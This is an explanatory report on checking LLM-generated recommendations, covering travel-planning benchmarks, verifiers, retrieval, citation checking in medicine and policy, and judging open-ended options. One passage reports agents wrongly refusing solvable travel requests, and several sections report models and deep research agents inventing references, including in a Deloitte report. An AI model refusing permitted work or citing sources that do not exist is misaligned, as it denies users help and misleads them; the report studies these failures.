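Sometimes the right answer is that the request is impossible, and a program can occasionally prove this without trying every combination. Suppose the cheapest flight costs €180, the cheapest room costs €210 for the whole stay, and the budget is €350. The trip costs at least €390, so no plan fits the budget. The program can also report that the budget is at least €40 too low, which is more useful than only rejecting the request.

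TREK's 267 impossible requests are of three kinds, 89 of each. The traveller asks for a hotel, attraction or type of car that does not exist, needs a direct flight that nobody operates, or has a budget too small for the cheapest possible trip. An agent gets credit only if it refuses and gives the right reason. GPT-5.6 did so for 97.0 per cent of these requests and the median agent for 84.3 per cent.

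These results are much better than those in AbstentionBench, where models often gave definite answers to unanswerable questions. The instructions probably account for some of the difference. TREK's prompt listed the three valid reasons for refusing and instructed agents to look up a hotel by name before declaring that it did not exist. The impossible requests were also fairly clear-cut. Each budget was at least 8 per cent too low, and no request was impossible solely because its constraints conflicted. Qi and colleagues suggest adding conflicts over opening hours, which would be a harder test.

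An agent can also refuse too readily. TREK's published rates imply that GPT-5.6 wrongly refused, or failed to answer, about 5 per cent of the solvable requests, and Qwen3-Next-80B about a third. A developer who measures only how often an agent catches impossible requests will miss these failures, because an agent that refuses everything would do very well on that measure.

A search that covers only some of the options can't show that no suitable option exists. TREK's search tool returns ten results by default, so it may miss a suitable hotel ranked eleventh. ATLAS handles this with a checker that returns one of three verdicts: the plan is valid, the plan is invalid, or no plan can work with the options found so far. The third verdict starts a new search. In one example, no accommodation in the chosen cities offered a private room and accepted children under ten, so the system suggested looking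 in a different city. A decision aid that hasn't searched the whole inventory should tell the user "none of the 40 hotels I checked fits" instead of "no hotel fits".

*Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a third possible response. At each turn of a conversation, the agent must produce a plan, ask a question or explain that no solution exists. Of the 18 models tested, Gemma-4-31B chose the expected response most often, on 90 per cent of turns. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote the best plans overall, chose it on 85 per cent. In conversations designed to include an unclear request, its accuracy fell to 77 per cent on the turn containing that request. If a traveller asks for "somewhere central" in a town with two centres, a plan for the wrong centre may still pass every test.

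### Rules, solvers, simulators and LLM judges

A developer can choose between several kinds of verifier, or combine them.

| Verifier | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | A program tests each constraint against stored facts | The same plan always gets the same result, with a reason | It tests only what someone has written down |
| Solver | A program searches for values that satisfy all the constraints together | It can find a plan or prove that none exists | It needs every constraint and option in formal terms, and the search may be slow |
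| Simulator | A program or an LLM goes through the plan one event at a time | It can reveal effects that build up, such as tiredness | Its results are only as good as its model of the traveller |
| LLM judge | An LLM reads the plan and gives a verdict | It can assess requirements in ordinary language | Its verdict may change between runs or depend on irrelevant features |

Qi and colleagues avoided LLM judges because research has found that they favour longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own writing. TREK's rules involve no such judgement, so anyone who runs them on the same plan will get the same score. Some benchmarks use both an LLM and fixed rules. In TravelPlanner, an earlier set of 1,225 trip requests, GPT-4-Turbo converts each written plan into a form that fixed rules can check. If the model misreads a price, the rules will test the wrong number.

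Trip+ uses rules to check opening hours and budgets, and LLMs for questions that rules cannot easily answer. Four LLMs each go through the itinerary from the point of view of a particular traveller and score every activity for qualities such as tiredness and stress, and the benchmark takes the median score. This method found fatigue in 97 per cent of the Gemini 3.1 Pro plans it was used to assess. The researchers had people review a sample of the ratings but acknowledge that an LLM cannot capture what a real traveller would feel. A warning that appears on nearly every plan also does not help travellers choose between them. Comparing two plans to show which involves less walking would be more useful.

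### Can models plan without outside help?

Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper that LLMs can't plan by themselves but can help with planning when paired with outside verifiers. According to Qi and colleagues' summary of this line of work, a plan that reads well may still fail when carried out, so a separate program should validate or construct it. The LLM would suggest plans and translate between the user's words and formal rules, while the separate program would decide whether a plan is valid.

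Results from newer models have weakened the claim that LLMs can't plan. On TravelPlanner, an early agent using GPT-4-Turbo passed all the tests on only 0.6 per cent of requests. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, a simple Gemini 2.5 Pro agent without a separate verifier passed them on 19.5 per cent of the 1,000 test requests. GPT-5.6's results on travel times in TREK are also evidence against a complete inability to plan.

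It is less clear that longer reasoning caused the progress. In TREK, the reasoning model Kimi-K2-Thinking did worse than Kimi-K2.5, but the models are different versions and the researchers do not treat this as a controlled comparison. The practical case for outside verifiers is still strong, because even the best agents in these benchmarks fail too often for a traveller to book their plans without checking them.

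ATLAS gives the most detailed evidence on how much checking and revising helps. The table shows the share of 180 TravelPlanner requests for which Gemini 2.5 Pro's final plan met every constraint.

| Method | Plans that met every constraint |
|---|---|
| Search, then plan | 20.6% |
| With one round of checking and revision | 29.4% |
| With up to three rounds | 31.1% |
| With up to three rounds, and new searches when nothing fits | 44.4% |

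Further rounds of checking soon stopped helping, because a model can't repair a plan if the search never found a suitable hotel. The full system reached 35.0 per cent on the 1,000 test requests, compared with 22.7 per cent for the best alternative. The gain was smaller with Claude Sonnet 4 (18.0 per cent against 12.1 per cent).

ATLAS's checker is itself an LLM. The system delivered a plan for every request, but more than half of the plans broke at least one constraint. Choi and colleagues suggest adding a formal solver to the checker. Qi and colleagues report that earlier systems with solvers scored well above LLMs alone on TravelPlanner. A solver's guarantee covers only the constraints it is given, and in practice finding those constraints is a large part of the task. Choi and colleagues point out that some of the earlier work with solvers assumed that all the constraints were known in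 advance.

When a model keeps proposing plans until a checker accepts one, the checker's mistakes limit how far the accepted plan can be trusted. Suppose 30 per cent of the model's plans are feasible, and the checker accepts 95 per cent of feasible plans and 10 per cent of infeasible ones. It then accepts about 36 per cent of all plans, and 80 per cent of those are feasible. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the checker accepts at least one plan rises to 89 per cent after five attempts, but about one in five accepted plans is still infeasible. This calculation ignores the possibility that useful feedback improves later attempts.

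When a request is impossible, every plan is infeasible, so each extra attempt is another chance for the checker to accept a plan wrongly. A checker that accepts 10 per cent of infeasible plans has a 41 per cent chance of accepting at least one of the first five (1 − 0.9⁵). A developer can reduce this risk by checking constraints with exact rules where possible and by limiting the number of attempts.

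Choi and colleagues also tested ATLAS with live web searches in August 2025. Its pass rate rose from 26.1 per cent to 83.9 per cent over three turns, while a simpler agent reached 58.9 per cent. But after each turn the researchers told the system which constraints its plan had broken. A traveller who doesn't know that the museum closes on Mondays can't give this feedback. Unless a reliable checker can give it instead, 26.1 per cent is a better guide than 83.9 per cent to the pass rate she would get.

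### What a passed check leaves open

An option can pass a rule-based check without meeting the user's need. TREK's list of hotel facilities for disabled travellers includes accessible entrances, ramps or lifts, adapted rooms and Braille signs, and a hotel passes if it has any one of them. A hotel with Braille signs but only steps at the entrance would therefore pass, even though a wheelchair user couldn't get in. This rule may be acceptable for comparing agents, but a decision aid needs to check for the specific facility the traveller requires.

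TREK's rule for the length of a visit is similarly loose. It never requires more than 60 minutes, so it accepts a one-hour visit to a theme park. Requiring the full recommended times would have ruled out 26 per cent of the timed visits in the researchers' own reference plans. The travel-time formula can be too strict, since it requires 45 minutes between two museums on the same square. Before relying on a rule, a developer can test it on a few plans known to be good or bad. The decision aid can also show the user each constraint in plain words, such as "step-free entrance required", so she can correct it before the search begins.

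Other requirements never become rules because nobody mentions them. Choi and colleagues give an example in which Gemini 2.5 Pro kept to the user's budget and dates but left out lunch on a day that began with a 9 a.m. arrival, and suggested a restaurant in a different city. In Trip+, 99 per cent of the Gemini 3.1 Pro plans analysed had a pacing problem, such as too little rest or tight connections. A developer can add rules for common omissions like these, but only the traveller knows about personal needs, such as having to lie down after lunch.

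The facts may also be wrong. Besides pass rates, Choi and colleagues measured how often everything in a plan both came from the search results and was accurate. After three turns with live search, this was true of over 92 per cent of ATLAS's plans, compared with 76 per cent for the simpler agent. Another LLM with its own search tool judged accuracy, so it may have accepted some of the same outdated pages as the planner. Official information can also be incomplete. WorldTravel uses travellers' reviews as well as official sites, because opening hours don't show that visitors may queue for half an hour at security.

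Even correct facts can change before the traveller books. In Trip+ conversations where bad weather, a closure or traffic disrupts a plan, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually identified the need to revise the itinerary, choosing the right type of response up to 90 per cent of the time. But its score for making the requested changes dropped to 60 per cent, and its score for keeping to earlier requirements to 77 per cent. A revised plan therefore needs a full check against the original request as well as the new facts. The decision aid should record when it fetched each price and time slot, and fetch them again just before the traveller pays. If two bookings depend on each other, the traveller can reserve the one with fewer free places first and choose a refundable rate for the other.

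## Checking the evidence for what an option is said to do

An LLM may recommend a treatment that a patient can get but has no good reason to take. A checker can't catch this error by confirming that the treatment exists and is feasible, and so also has to examine the evidence for the recommendation. In medicine, law and policy, that evidence is usually a cited study, guideline or judgment.

### Four questions about one treatment

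*The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* (Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes an invented patient, a 36-year-old man with chronic hepatitis B, a lasting viral infection of the liver. His blood contains 3,000 international units of viral DNA per millilitre (IU/mL) and too much ALT, a liver enzyme. Suppose an LLM advises him to wait, citing a World Health Organization (WHO) guideline under which antiviral treatment starts above 20,000 IU/mL. The table applies four questions to this advice.

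| Question | How to check | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look for the guideline on the WHO's website | Yes, the WHO published it in 2015 |
| Does it support the claim? | Read the passage on viral DNA | Yes, the threshold is 20,000 IU/mL |
| Does it apply to this case? | Compare him with the patients the passage covers | Yes, he is an adult with chronic hepatitis B |
| Is it current? | Look for a later edition | No, a new edition replaced it in March 2024 |

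The 2024 edition lowers the threshold to 2,000 IU/mL for patients with raised ALT, so it supports treating him now. The same questions apply to the new source. It sets the upper limit of normal ALT at 30 units per litre for men and 19 for women, so with 3,000 IU/mL of viral DNA, an ALT level of 25 would qualify a woman for treatment but not a man. The man might still qualify, because the guideline also recommends treating patients with significant liver scarring, whatever their viral DNA level.

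### Retrieval-augmented generation

A model whose training ended before March 2024 can't have learned the new threshold. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can supply it from a collection of documents:

1. A program splits the documents into passages and converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It converts the user's question into a vector in the same way.
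3. It ranks the passages by how close their vectors are to the question's.
4. It adds the closest passages to the prompt and asks the model to answer from them.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a question vector q and a passage vector d, it is

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

and equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way. It measures whether two texts are about the same thing, which is a different matter from whether one supports the other. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) makes this point about AI research tools. Support runs in one direction, from evidence to claim, whereas cos(q, d) always equals cos(d, q). A passage reporting that a herbal tea does nothing for migraine would therefore rank high for a question about whether the tea works. The 2015 and 2024 hepatitis guidelines would also rank close together, so a developer should remove superseded editions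 from the collection.

Siepmann and colleagues skipped the search and attached the whole 2024 guideline to the prompt. They tested GPT-4 in April 2024, a few days after the guideline came out, on five invented patients for whom the recommendations had changed. Seven physicians judged 51 per cent of the answers consistent with the new guideline when GPT-4 answered without the document, and 91 per cent when it had the document. The researchers chose cases in which outdated knowledge would mislead, so the 51 per cent doesn't show how accurate GPT-4 is in general. The 91 per cent shows that a model can still go wrong with the right document, although the physicians often disagreed about which answers were consistent.

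Deep research agents, a newer kind of tool, run many searches, read the results and write a long report with citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3 to 13 per cent of the web addresses cited by such agents and other commercial LLMs were invented. It also cites an earlier benchmark in which the share of citations whose page supported the claim ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI Deep Research to 94 per cent for Claude with search. Support rates are inflated if they leave out pages that don't exist. If 10 of 100 links are invented and 81 of the other 90 pages support their claims, the support rate is 90 per cent among real pages but 81 per cent overall.

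Older models without search invented references more often. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which 55 per cent of GPT-3.5's citations and 18 per cent of GPT-4's were fabricated, and a 2025 study in which about one in five of GPT-4o's were. The tasks differed, so these figures don't measure the benefit of search, but they suggest that it helps models cite references that exist.

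A citation can be wrong even when its source is real. In *ReportBench* (2025), OpenAI Deep Research described a paper's method correctly but credited it to a researcher named Kulkarni, who had written about the same subject elsewhere. *BizSage* (2026) reports that InternAgent-1.5, a research agent, invented only five references, but about 40 per cent of its valid ones came from unrelated fields. The BizSage researchers were comparing it with their own system, so they had a reason to look hard for faults in InternAgent-1.5. A program that only checks whether links work would miss both kinds of error. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) warns that working links to relevant pages can create a false sense of trust.

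### Checking one claim at a time

A recommendation often contains several claims, and a citation at the end may support only one of them. A claim-by-claim check has four steps:

1. Split the recommendation into claims that can each be true or false.
2. Find the passage cited for each claim.
3. Label the passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither.
4. Correct or remove the claims that fail, then decide whether the rest still justify the option.

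The last step matters because claims differ in importance. If four of five claims about the hepatitis patient have support, the score is 80 per cent, even if the unsupported claim is the treatment threshold, which is the main reason for the advice.

Quotation makes step 2 easier. The prompt in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) gives a clinical assistant selected guideline sections and tells it to write two or three sentences, with citations that include the section's identifier and an exact quotation. A program can then search the section for the quoted words without using an LLM.

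An exact quotation may not support the claim it is cited for. For example, the WHO's 2024 hepatitis guideline states that doctors "may" consider the drug tenofovir for all infected pregnant women where two tests are unavailable. A model could quote this sentence accurately and then write that the WHO recommends tenofovir for every infected pregnant woman. That claim is stronger than the source and omits the condition that the tests are unavailable, so someone has to compare the meaning as well as the words.

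### Comparing advice with a guideline

In some fields, experts have already weighed the evidence and published guidelines. *CancerGUIDE* (2025) treats a lung cancer guideline as a decision tree, in which each branching point is a clinical decision and each path ends in a treatment. Oncologists read patients' notes and recorded each patient's path through the tree. Comparing a model's path with the oncologists' path can show whether the model reached an acceptable treatment through a wrong step, such as misreading the stage of the cancer.

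*Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries* (Johnson and Gaissmaier, 2026) compared advice from 35 LLMs with all 142 recommendations of the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that grades preventive services (screening, counselling and drugs). For each recommendation, a simulated user from the relevant group asked whether to have the service. In 2025, the models' advice matched the panel's in 45.19 per cent of cases for the worst model and 66.92 per cent for the best. In 2026, with a partly new set of models, the range was 50.36 to 87.77 per cent.

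Most mismatches were answers that avoided a definite recommendation, so these figures don't show that models recommended unsupported care in the remaining cases. Avoiding a recommendation is sometimes right, since the panel found insufficient evidence for 58 of the 142 services. Asking a model to grade the evidence on the panel's scale distinguishes insufficient evidence from a recommendation against a service, and the best model in 2026 gave the right grade 94.37 per cent of the time. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also raised the best match rate for ordinary advice to 95.96 per cent.

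Advice that matches a guideline may still be wrong for the patient. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, three critical care physicians reviewed 20 LLM recommendations about breathing support. They judged 95 per cent consistent with the guidelines but agreed with only 65 per cent. The explanations contained mistakes in three cases and left out important clinical information in six. The sample is small, but the gap between consistency and agreement shows why the third question, whether the evidence applies to this case, needs its own check.

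### A verifier that uses guidelines

Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, built a verifier called GLEAN that estimates the probability that an LLM agent's diagnosis is right. The agent examines a patient's records step by step, for example by requesting a blood test and then a scan. GLEAN works as follows:

1. It retrieves one or three guidelines relevant to the agent's diagnosis.
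2. For each step, an LLM judge answers whether the step fits the guideline. The probability of "yes", as a share of the probabilities of "yes" and "no", is the rating s.
3. GLEAN turns the ratings into log odds and adds them up, with each step counting half as much as the one after it.
4. A formula fitted to 100 diagnoses with known answers converts the total into a probability.
5. If the result is too uncertain, GLEAN consults another guideline and two guidelines for competing diagnoses. A step that fits a rival diagnosis well then counts for less.

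With one guideline and T steps, the total and the probability are

S = Σ_t 0.5^(T−t) × ln( s_t / (1 − s_t) )

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(wS + b))

where w and b come from the 100 known cases. Suppose a patient's history fits the guideline (0.9), the physical examination does not (0.3) and the scan does (0.8). The log odds are 2.20, −0.85 and 1.39, so S = 0.25 × 2.20 − 0.5 × 0.85 + 1.39 = 1.51. With w = 1 and b = 0, the diagnosis has an 82 per cent chance of being right.

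The researchers used hospital records of patients with one of three abdominal diseases. For each of two open models, they collected 2,000 diagnostic runs, half of them correct, and compared GLEAN with eight other verifiers. The table gives each verifier's AUROC on the larger model, Qwen3-30B. AUROC is the chance that a verifier scores a randomly chosen correct diagnosis above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect verifier scores 1.

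| Verifier | Diverticulitis | Cholecystitis | Pancreatitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability that the answer is true | 0.785 | 0.738 | 0.751 |
| LLM judge's score | 0.817 | 0.755 | 0.766 |
| Self-consistency over 16 runs | 0.913 | 0.849 | 0.823 |
| Semantic entropy over 16 runs | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.799 |
| Model rechecks the answer | 0.768 | 0.791 | 0.757 |
| Probability of truth, with a guideline | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.859 |
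| Med-PRM, trained on medical questions | 0.810 | 0.752 | 0.611 |
| Verifier trained on the same 100 cases | 0.823 | 0.833 | 0.715 |
| GLEAN, one guideline | 0.915 | 0.889 | 0.837 |
| GLEAN, three guidelines | 0.979 | 0.956 | 0.890 |
| GLEAN, three guidelines and extra checks | 0.986 | 0.958 | 0.906 |

With one guideline, GLEAN was barely better than self-consistency for diverticulitis and worse than the simpler guideline method for pancreatitis. It clearly outperformed them only with three guidelines. Its probabilities were also more accurate. With the extra checks, its Brier score (lower is better) ranged from 0.045 to 0.119 across the diseases, compared with 0.153 to 0.184 for the best of the other methods.

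A verifier can also choose between attempts. When the agent made 16 attempts at each case and GLEAN picked the highest-scoring one, Qwen3-30B's accuracy rose from 58.9 to 78.3 per cent, compared with 70.0 per cent for self-consistency. Three clinicians who reviewed 50 runs rated GLEAN's usefulness at 4.67 out of 5.

All of this evidence concerns diagnosis, where the records contain a right answer. Treatment options are harder to test because two may be equally defensible. The researchers also acknowledge that guidelines can be out of date. GLEAN depends on detailed guidance too. On the smaller model, its AUROC with one guideline was 0.857 with the full text, 0.757 with a short summary and 0.632 with an empty document.

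### Using one LLM to check another

Researchers disagree about how far to trust an LLM as a checker. Johnson and Gaissmaier relied on one because people could not have rated all 5,396 answers to their main questions. GPT-4.1-mini compared each answer with the panel's recommendation twice, and its two verdicts differed for 5.5 per cent of answers in 2025 and 3.2 per cent in 2026. This is good repeatability, but it does not show that the verdicts were correct, because the model could make the same mistake twice and the researchers did not rate the answers themselves. Ravikumar's catalogue judge was tested against human labels and was wrong about 12 per cent of items.

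Zhang and colleagues are more sceptical of model judgement without outside knowledge. They took the half of the diagnoses that each verifier rated most highly and measured what share of all the mistakes it contained. A random half would contain 50 per cent. When the smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged whether its own diagnosis was true, the share was 39 per cent. GLEAN reduced this to 24 per cent with one guideline, and to 13 per cent with three guidelines and the extra checks.

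The difference between the tasks helps reconcile the two positions. Johnson and Gaissmaier's rater was given the official recommendation and only had to compare two texts, while Qwen2.5-7B needed medical knowledge. A developer should therefore give an LLM checker the source passage and ask a narrow question about it. Even then, a person should label a sample, because 13 per cent is still a high error rate for the diagnoses a verifier rates most trustworthy.

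An LLM judge also can't score recommendations that nobody has labelled. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), the judge checks whether a model's answer contains one known guideline recommendation and doesn't score any others. An answer could include that recommendation along with three unsupported ones and still get full marks.

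### Policy advice with invented references

In July 2025 the consultancy Deloitte delivered a report to Australia's employment department on the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software that penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. A month later, a journalist passed on an academic's concerns about its references. According to letters from the department's deputy secretary and their attachments (Rishniw, 2025), the report cited two works attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford that she confirmed did not exist. It also cited a real article by Terry Carney, under a wrong title, to support a principle of modular software design, whereas the journalist's enquiry described the article as an argument against excessive conditions on welfare. The works attributed to Crawford fail the first of the four questions, and Carney's article appears to fail the second. Information Age's *Deloitte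 to refund government over AI errors* adds that the report included a fake reference to a court decision.

Deloitte acknowledged that generative AI had probably contributed to the errors. The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI tools to analyse computer code, but Deloitte had also used AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a legal case. In September, Deloitte corrected the references, rewrote the case summary and edited the wording. It did not change the findings or recommendations, and told the department that the corrections did not affect them. The department asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, and Deloitte (2025) later apologised for not following its own review procedures.

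The recommendations may well have had other support, since Deloitte also used interviews, departmental records and a technical evaluation of the software. But Deloitte's own chief risk officer oversaw the review that led to the corrections. The corrected version of Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) still states that the firm did not independently verify its sources unless otherwise noted, and the department published a further corrected final report in February 2026. An outside reader would need to know which evidence each recommendation relied on to judge whether it should have changed. A decision aid can store this information and automatically send a recommendation back for review when one of its references fails a check.

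South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026 after journalists found that at least 6 of its 67 academic references did not exist, according to ABP Live's *South Africa Pulled Its AI Policy*. In the United States, a federal judge examined new conditions for teenage pregnancy prevention grants that favoured abstinence. HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026) reports that two of the seven articles cited in the grant documents appeared to be invented and three were not in the journals named. The judge saw signs of AI use, though the health department had not commented.

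The judge blocked the conditions while the case continues, calling them "likely arbitrary and capricious". *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program* (Langreo, 2026) reports that the judge did not restore grants the department had already cancelled. He also wrote that the administration may form its own views on teenage pregnancy and pursue policies based on them, but may not impose conditions that are unexplained, unreasonable or contrary to what Congress intended.

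## Judging options when there is no catalogue or rule

A café owner whose lunch trade has fallen asks an LLM how she could earn more. It suggests opening on Friday evenings, delivering lunches to offices and selling coffee by monthly subscription. A program could check these ideas against her budget, but there is no list of valid answers and no rule for predicting whether customers would come. Personal advice, ethical dilemmas and research plans raise the same difficulty. People usually judge such options by reading the proposals, or ask another LLM to judge them. Several studies have measured these judgements, and in one, researchers also carried out the proposals to see whether the ratings matched the results.

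### What readers prefer

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind ATLAS, collected 307 moral dilemmas in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*. About half are based on film plots and half on situations that an AI system might face. Each dilemma came with two options, and the researchers added a compromise, which keeps an important aim of each original option, and a reframed alternative, which changes the problem itself. For example, if a manager must either report a struggling employee or cover for him, a compromise would be to give him a month to improve and report him only if he doesn't. A reframed alternative would be to ask whether anyone could cope with his workload.

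People wrote the added alternatives for 164 of the dilemmas. Three LLMs then wrote their own for the same dilemmas, and 61 online evaluators compared a sample of the alternatives in pairs. The table shows how often each source won against the other three.

| Source | Compromise: overall | Compromise: feasibility | Reframed: overall | Reframed: feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 29.3% | 33.3% | 23.7% | 43.0% |
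| GPT-5 | 58.0% | 49.8% | 67.7% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2% | 57.3% | 55.2% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 57.2% | 59.5% | 53.5% | 33.8% |

Evaluators preferred all three models' alternatives to the human ones overall. They liked GPT-5's best but rated its compromises the least feasible of the three models'. If every comparison has a winner, the four rates in each column should add up to 200 per cent. The first three columns come within two points of that, but the last adds up to only 180. Ties or a misprint could explain the difference, so it is unclear whether the human alternatives really beat Qwen's on feasibility.

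Two trained evaluators also rated the alternatives using a checklist, and their ratings partly support these findings. Claude's alternatives scored highest for fitting the legal, practical and social limits of the situation, with 86.5 out of 100 for both compromises and reframed alternatives. GPT-5's scored 85.3 for compromises and 79.5 for reframed alternatives, while those written by people scored 80.0 and 76.0. GPT-5 scored highest on most other questions, including the ethical ones, which philosophy specialists assessed.

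The human writers were a fairly weak standard of comparison. They were graduate students or graduates who aimed to cover at least 15 dilemmas in about two hours, or around eight minutes for each pair of alternatives. They knew nothing about the people involved beyond a short text. A model that outperforms them might still do worse than an accountant who has known the café for ten years.

### Language models as judges

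Choi and colleagues also asked people and 15 LLMs to choose one of the four options in each dilemma. They used the human-written alternatives for 164 dilemmas and GPT-5's alternatives for the other 143. The table shows how often each group chose an added alternative instead of one of the original two.

| Who chose | When people wrote the alternatives | When GPT-5 wrote them |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
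| Average of 15 LLMs | 41.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 90.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.4% | 66.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 23.2% | 74.8% |

Models from other companies showed the same pattern, so GPT-5 was not just favouring its own work. But the comparison does not establish the cause. No dilemma appeared with both human and GPT-5 alternatives, so the two groups of dilemmas may have differed in other ways. For example, the original options may have been less attractive in the GPT-5 group. This is less likely, though still possible, because people chose among the same options and their rate hardly changed. The models may also have responded to the quality or wording of GPT-5's alternatives. To separate these causes, researchers would need to test human and GPT-5 alternatives on the same dilemmas.

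The models' choices also depended on the prompt. The main prompt included instructions to consider whether each option was ethical, was feasible and helped to resolve the conflict. When the researchers gave 12 of the models a neutral prompt, all 12 chose the added alternatives less often. GPT-4o's rate, for instance, fell from 56.0 to 46.3 per cent. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier work that found large differences in LLM judges' performance between tasks. It also reports that LLM reviews of research papers focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviews.

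If the café owner adds her own idea to the generated list and asks an LLM to rank all the options, it may rank hers lower because of how she wrote it. A developer can reduce this risk by putting every option into the same format and hiding who wrote it. This won't remove every difference in style, so the developer should also compare the model's rankings with those of people who know the subject.

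### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

The strongest evidence on judging options from their written descriptions comes from research on language models. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned one research idea to each of 43 researchers. Experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other 24. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. The table compares their ratings with those an earlier group of experts gave the same ideas from their written descriptions alone.

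| Rating out of 10 | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | LLM ideas, on paper | LLM ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The LLM ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the experiments and lower on all four afterwards. Their ratings fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. The LLM ideas lost their early lead, but the study does not show that they were worse, because the final difference between the two groups was not statistically significant when each idea counted once.

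The reviewers' comments suggest why. Experts who read only the proposals often assumed that the method would work. Those who saw the results could check whether it did, and they also noticed high computing costs and missing comparisons with earlier methods. Reviewers of one LLM proposal were excited that it included ratings by native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out replaced the speakers with an LLM judge to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings. Six LLM ideas had a planned human evaluation replaced in this way, but excluding those ideas did not change the main result.

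All the ideas were about prompting language models, and the LLM dates from 2024. Newer models may produce ideas that hold up better, and business or personal decisions may be easier or harder to judge in advance. Still, the study is a good reason not to treat the high ratings in the moral dilemmas as evidence that those alternatives would work. Choi and colleagues make the same point about their own results, since nobody carried out the alternatives.

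Si and colleagues also found that ratings before and after the experiments were mostly only weakly correlated. A simple model shows what this means for someone choosing from a list. Let r be the correlation between ratings on paper and real results, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. If both follow a normal distribution, an option rated z standard deviations above average will turn out, on average,

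r × z

standard deviations above average. The best-rated of ten options is typically 1.54 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.2, its real result will be only about 0.31 above average. If the café owner instead tried three options at random and kept the best, she could expect a result 0.85 above average, as long as the trials showed how good each option really was. Trials cost more than reading, but they don't have to be very accurate to be worth more than a weak rating.

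### Suggestions the list leaves out

Even accurate ratings can't help with an option that isn't on the list. Kostiuk, Seyfried and Reed (2025), in *Automating Alternative Generation in Decision-Making*, looked for such gaps using 106 requests for advice on the website Reddit. They broke the replies into separate actions, about 14 per request on average, and asked three small LLMs to suggest actions for the same problems. If M is the set of different actions a model suggested and H is the set from the human replies, two of their measures are

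crowd intersection = |M ∩ H| / |H|

creativity = |M − H| / |H|

The first is the share of human suggestions that the model also made. The second is the number of suggestions that only the model made, divided by the number of human suggestions.

The models rarely repeated themselves, and for every 14 human suggestions they made roughly 16 to 22 that nobody on Reddit had made. But they matched only 1.6 to 4.3 per cent of the human suggestions, and only 2.1 to 6.5 per cent of the actions that the people asking for advice said they had taken or planned to take.

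These figures probably exaggerate how much the models missed. Two actions matched only if they had the same meaning, people, order and conditions, so "tell your colleague" and "tell your colleague if you value the friendship" would count as different. Even when two annotators extracted actions from the same posts, 36 per cent of their entries had no match on the other's list. A second group of Reddit users might also have made quite different suggestions from the first, but the study did not test this.

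The creativity score has the opposite weakness, because an irrelevant suggestion raises it as much as a good one. The researchers did review 327 of the generated actions by hand and found most useful, though the raters agreed only moderately. They used models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, so larger models may cover more of the human suggestions. The results support using a small model to add to a list that people have made, but not to replace that list.

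### Objectives that overlap

The café owner also needs objectives to judge her options, and an LLM can suggest these too. Simon and Siebert, in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, tested this on six decisions, such as how to prepare large buildings for evacuation, for which decision analysts had already published objectives. GPT-4o Mini wrote two lists for each decision, one from a simple prompt and one from a prompt that explained what makes a good set of objectives. The researchers scored the lists from 1 to 7 on nine properties, and at least one author of each original analysis reviewed the scores.

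The individual objectives were mostly good, with median scores between 5 and 6.25 on four properties such as being easy to understand and possible to measure. The lists as a whole were much weaker, with medians of 3 for avoiding repetition, 2.75 for completeness and 2 for conciseness. Eleven of the twelve lists contained 20 objectives, yet both evacuation lists left out the risk to rescue workers. Keeney, who wrote the original evacuation analysis, thought both lists were "better than most individuals could create" but unsuitable for a serious decision analysis.

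The most common fault was to mix fundamental objectives, which people want for their own sake, with means objectives, which matter only because they help to achieve something else. This can change the decision. The café owner might score two of her options like this:

| Objective | Friday evenings | Office lunches |
|---|---|---|
| More customers | 8 | 5 |
| More income | 8 | 5 |
| More free time | 3 | 8 |
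| Average | 6.3 | 6.0 |

Friday evenings rank first. But she wants more customers only because they bring in income, so the table counts the same benefit twice. Without the first row, office lunches score higher, 6.5 to 5.5.

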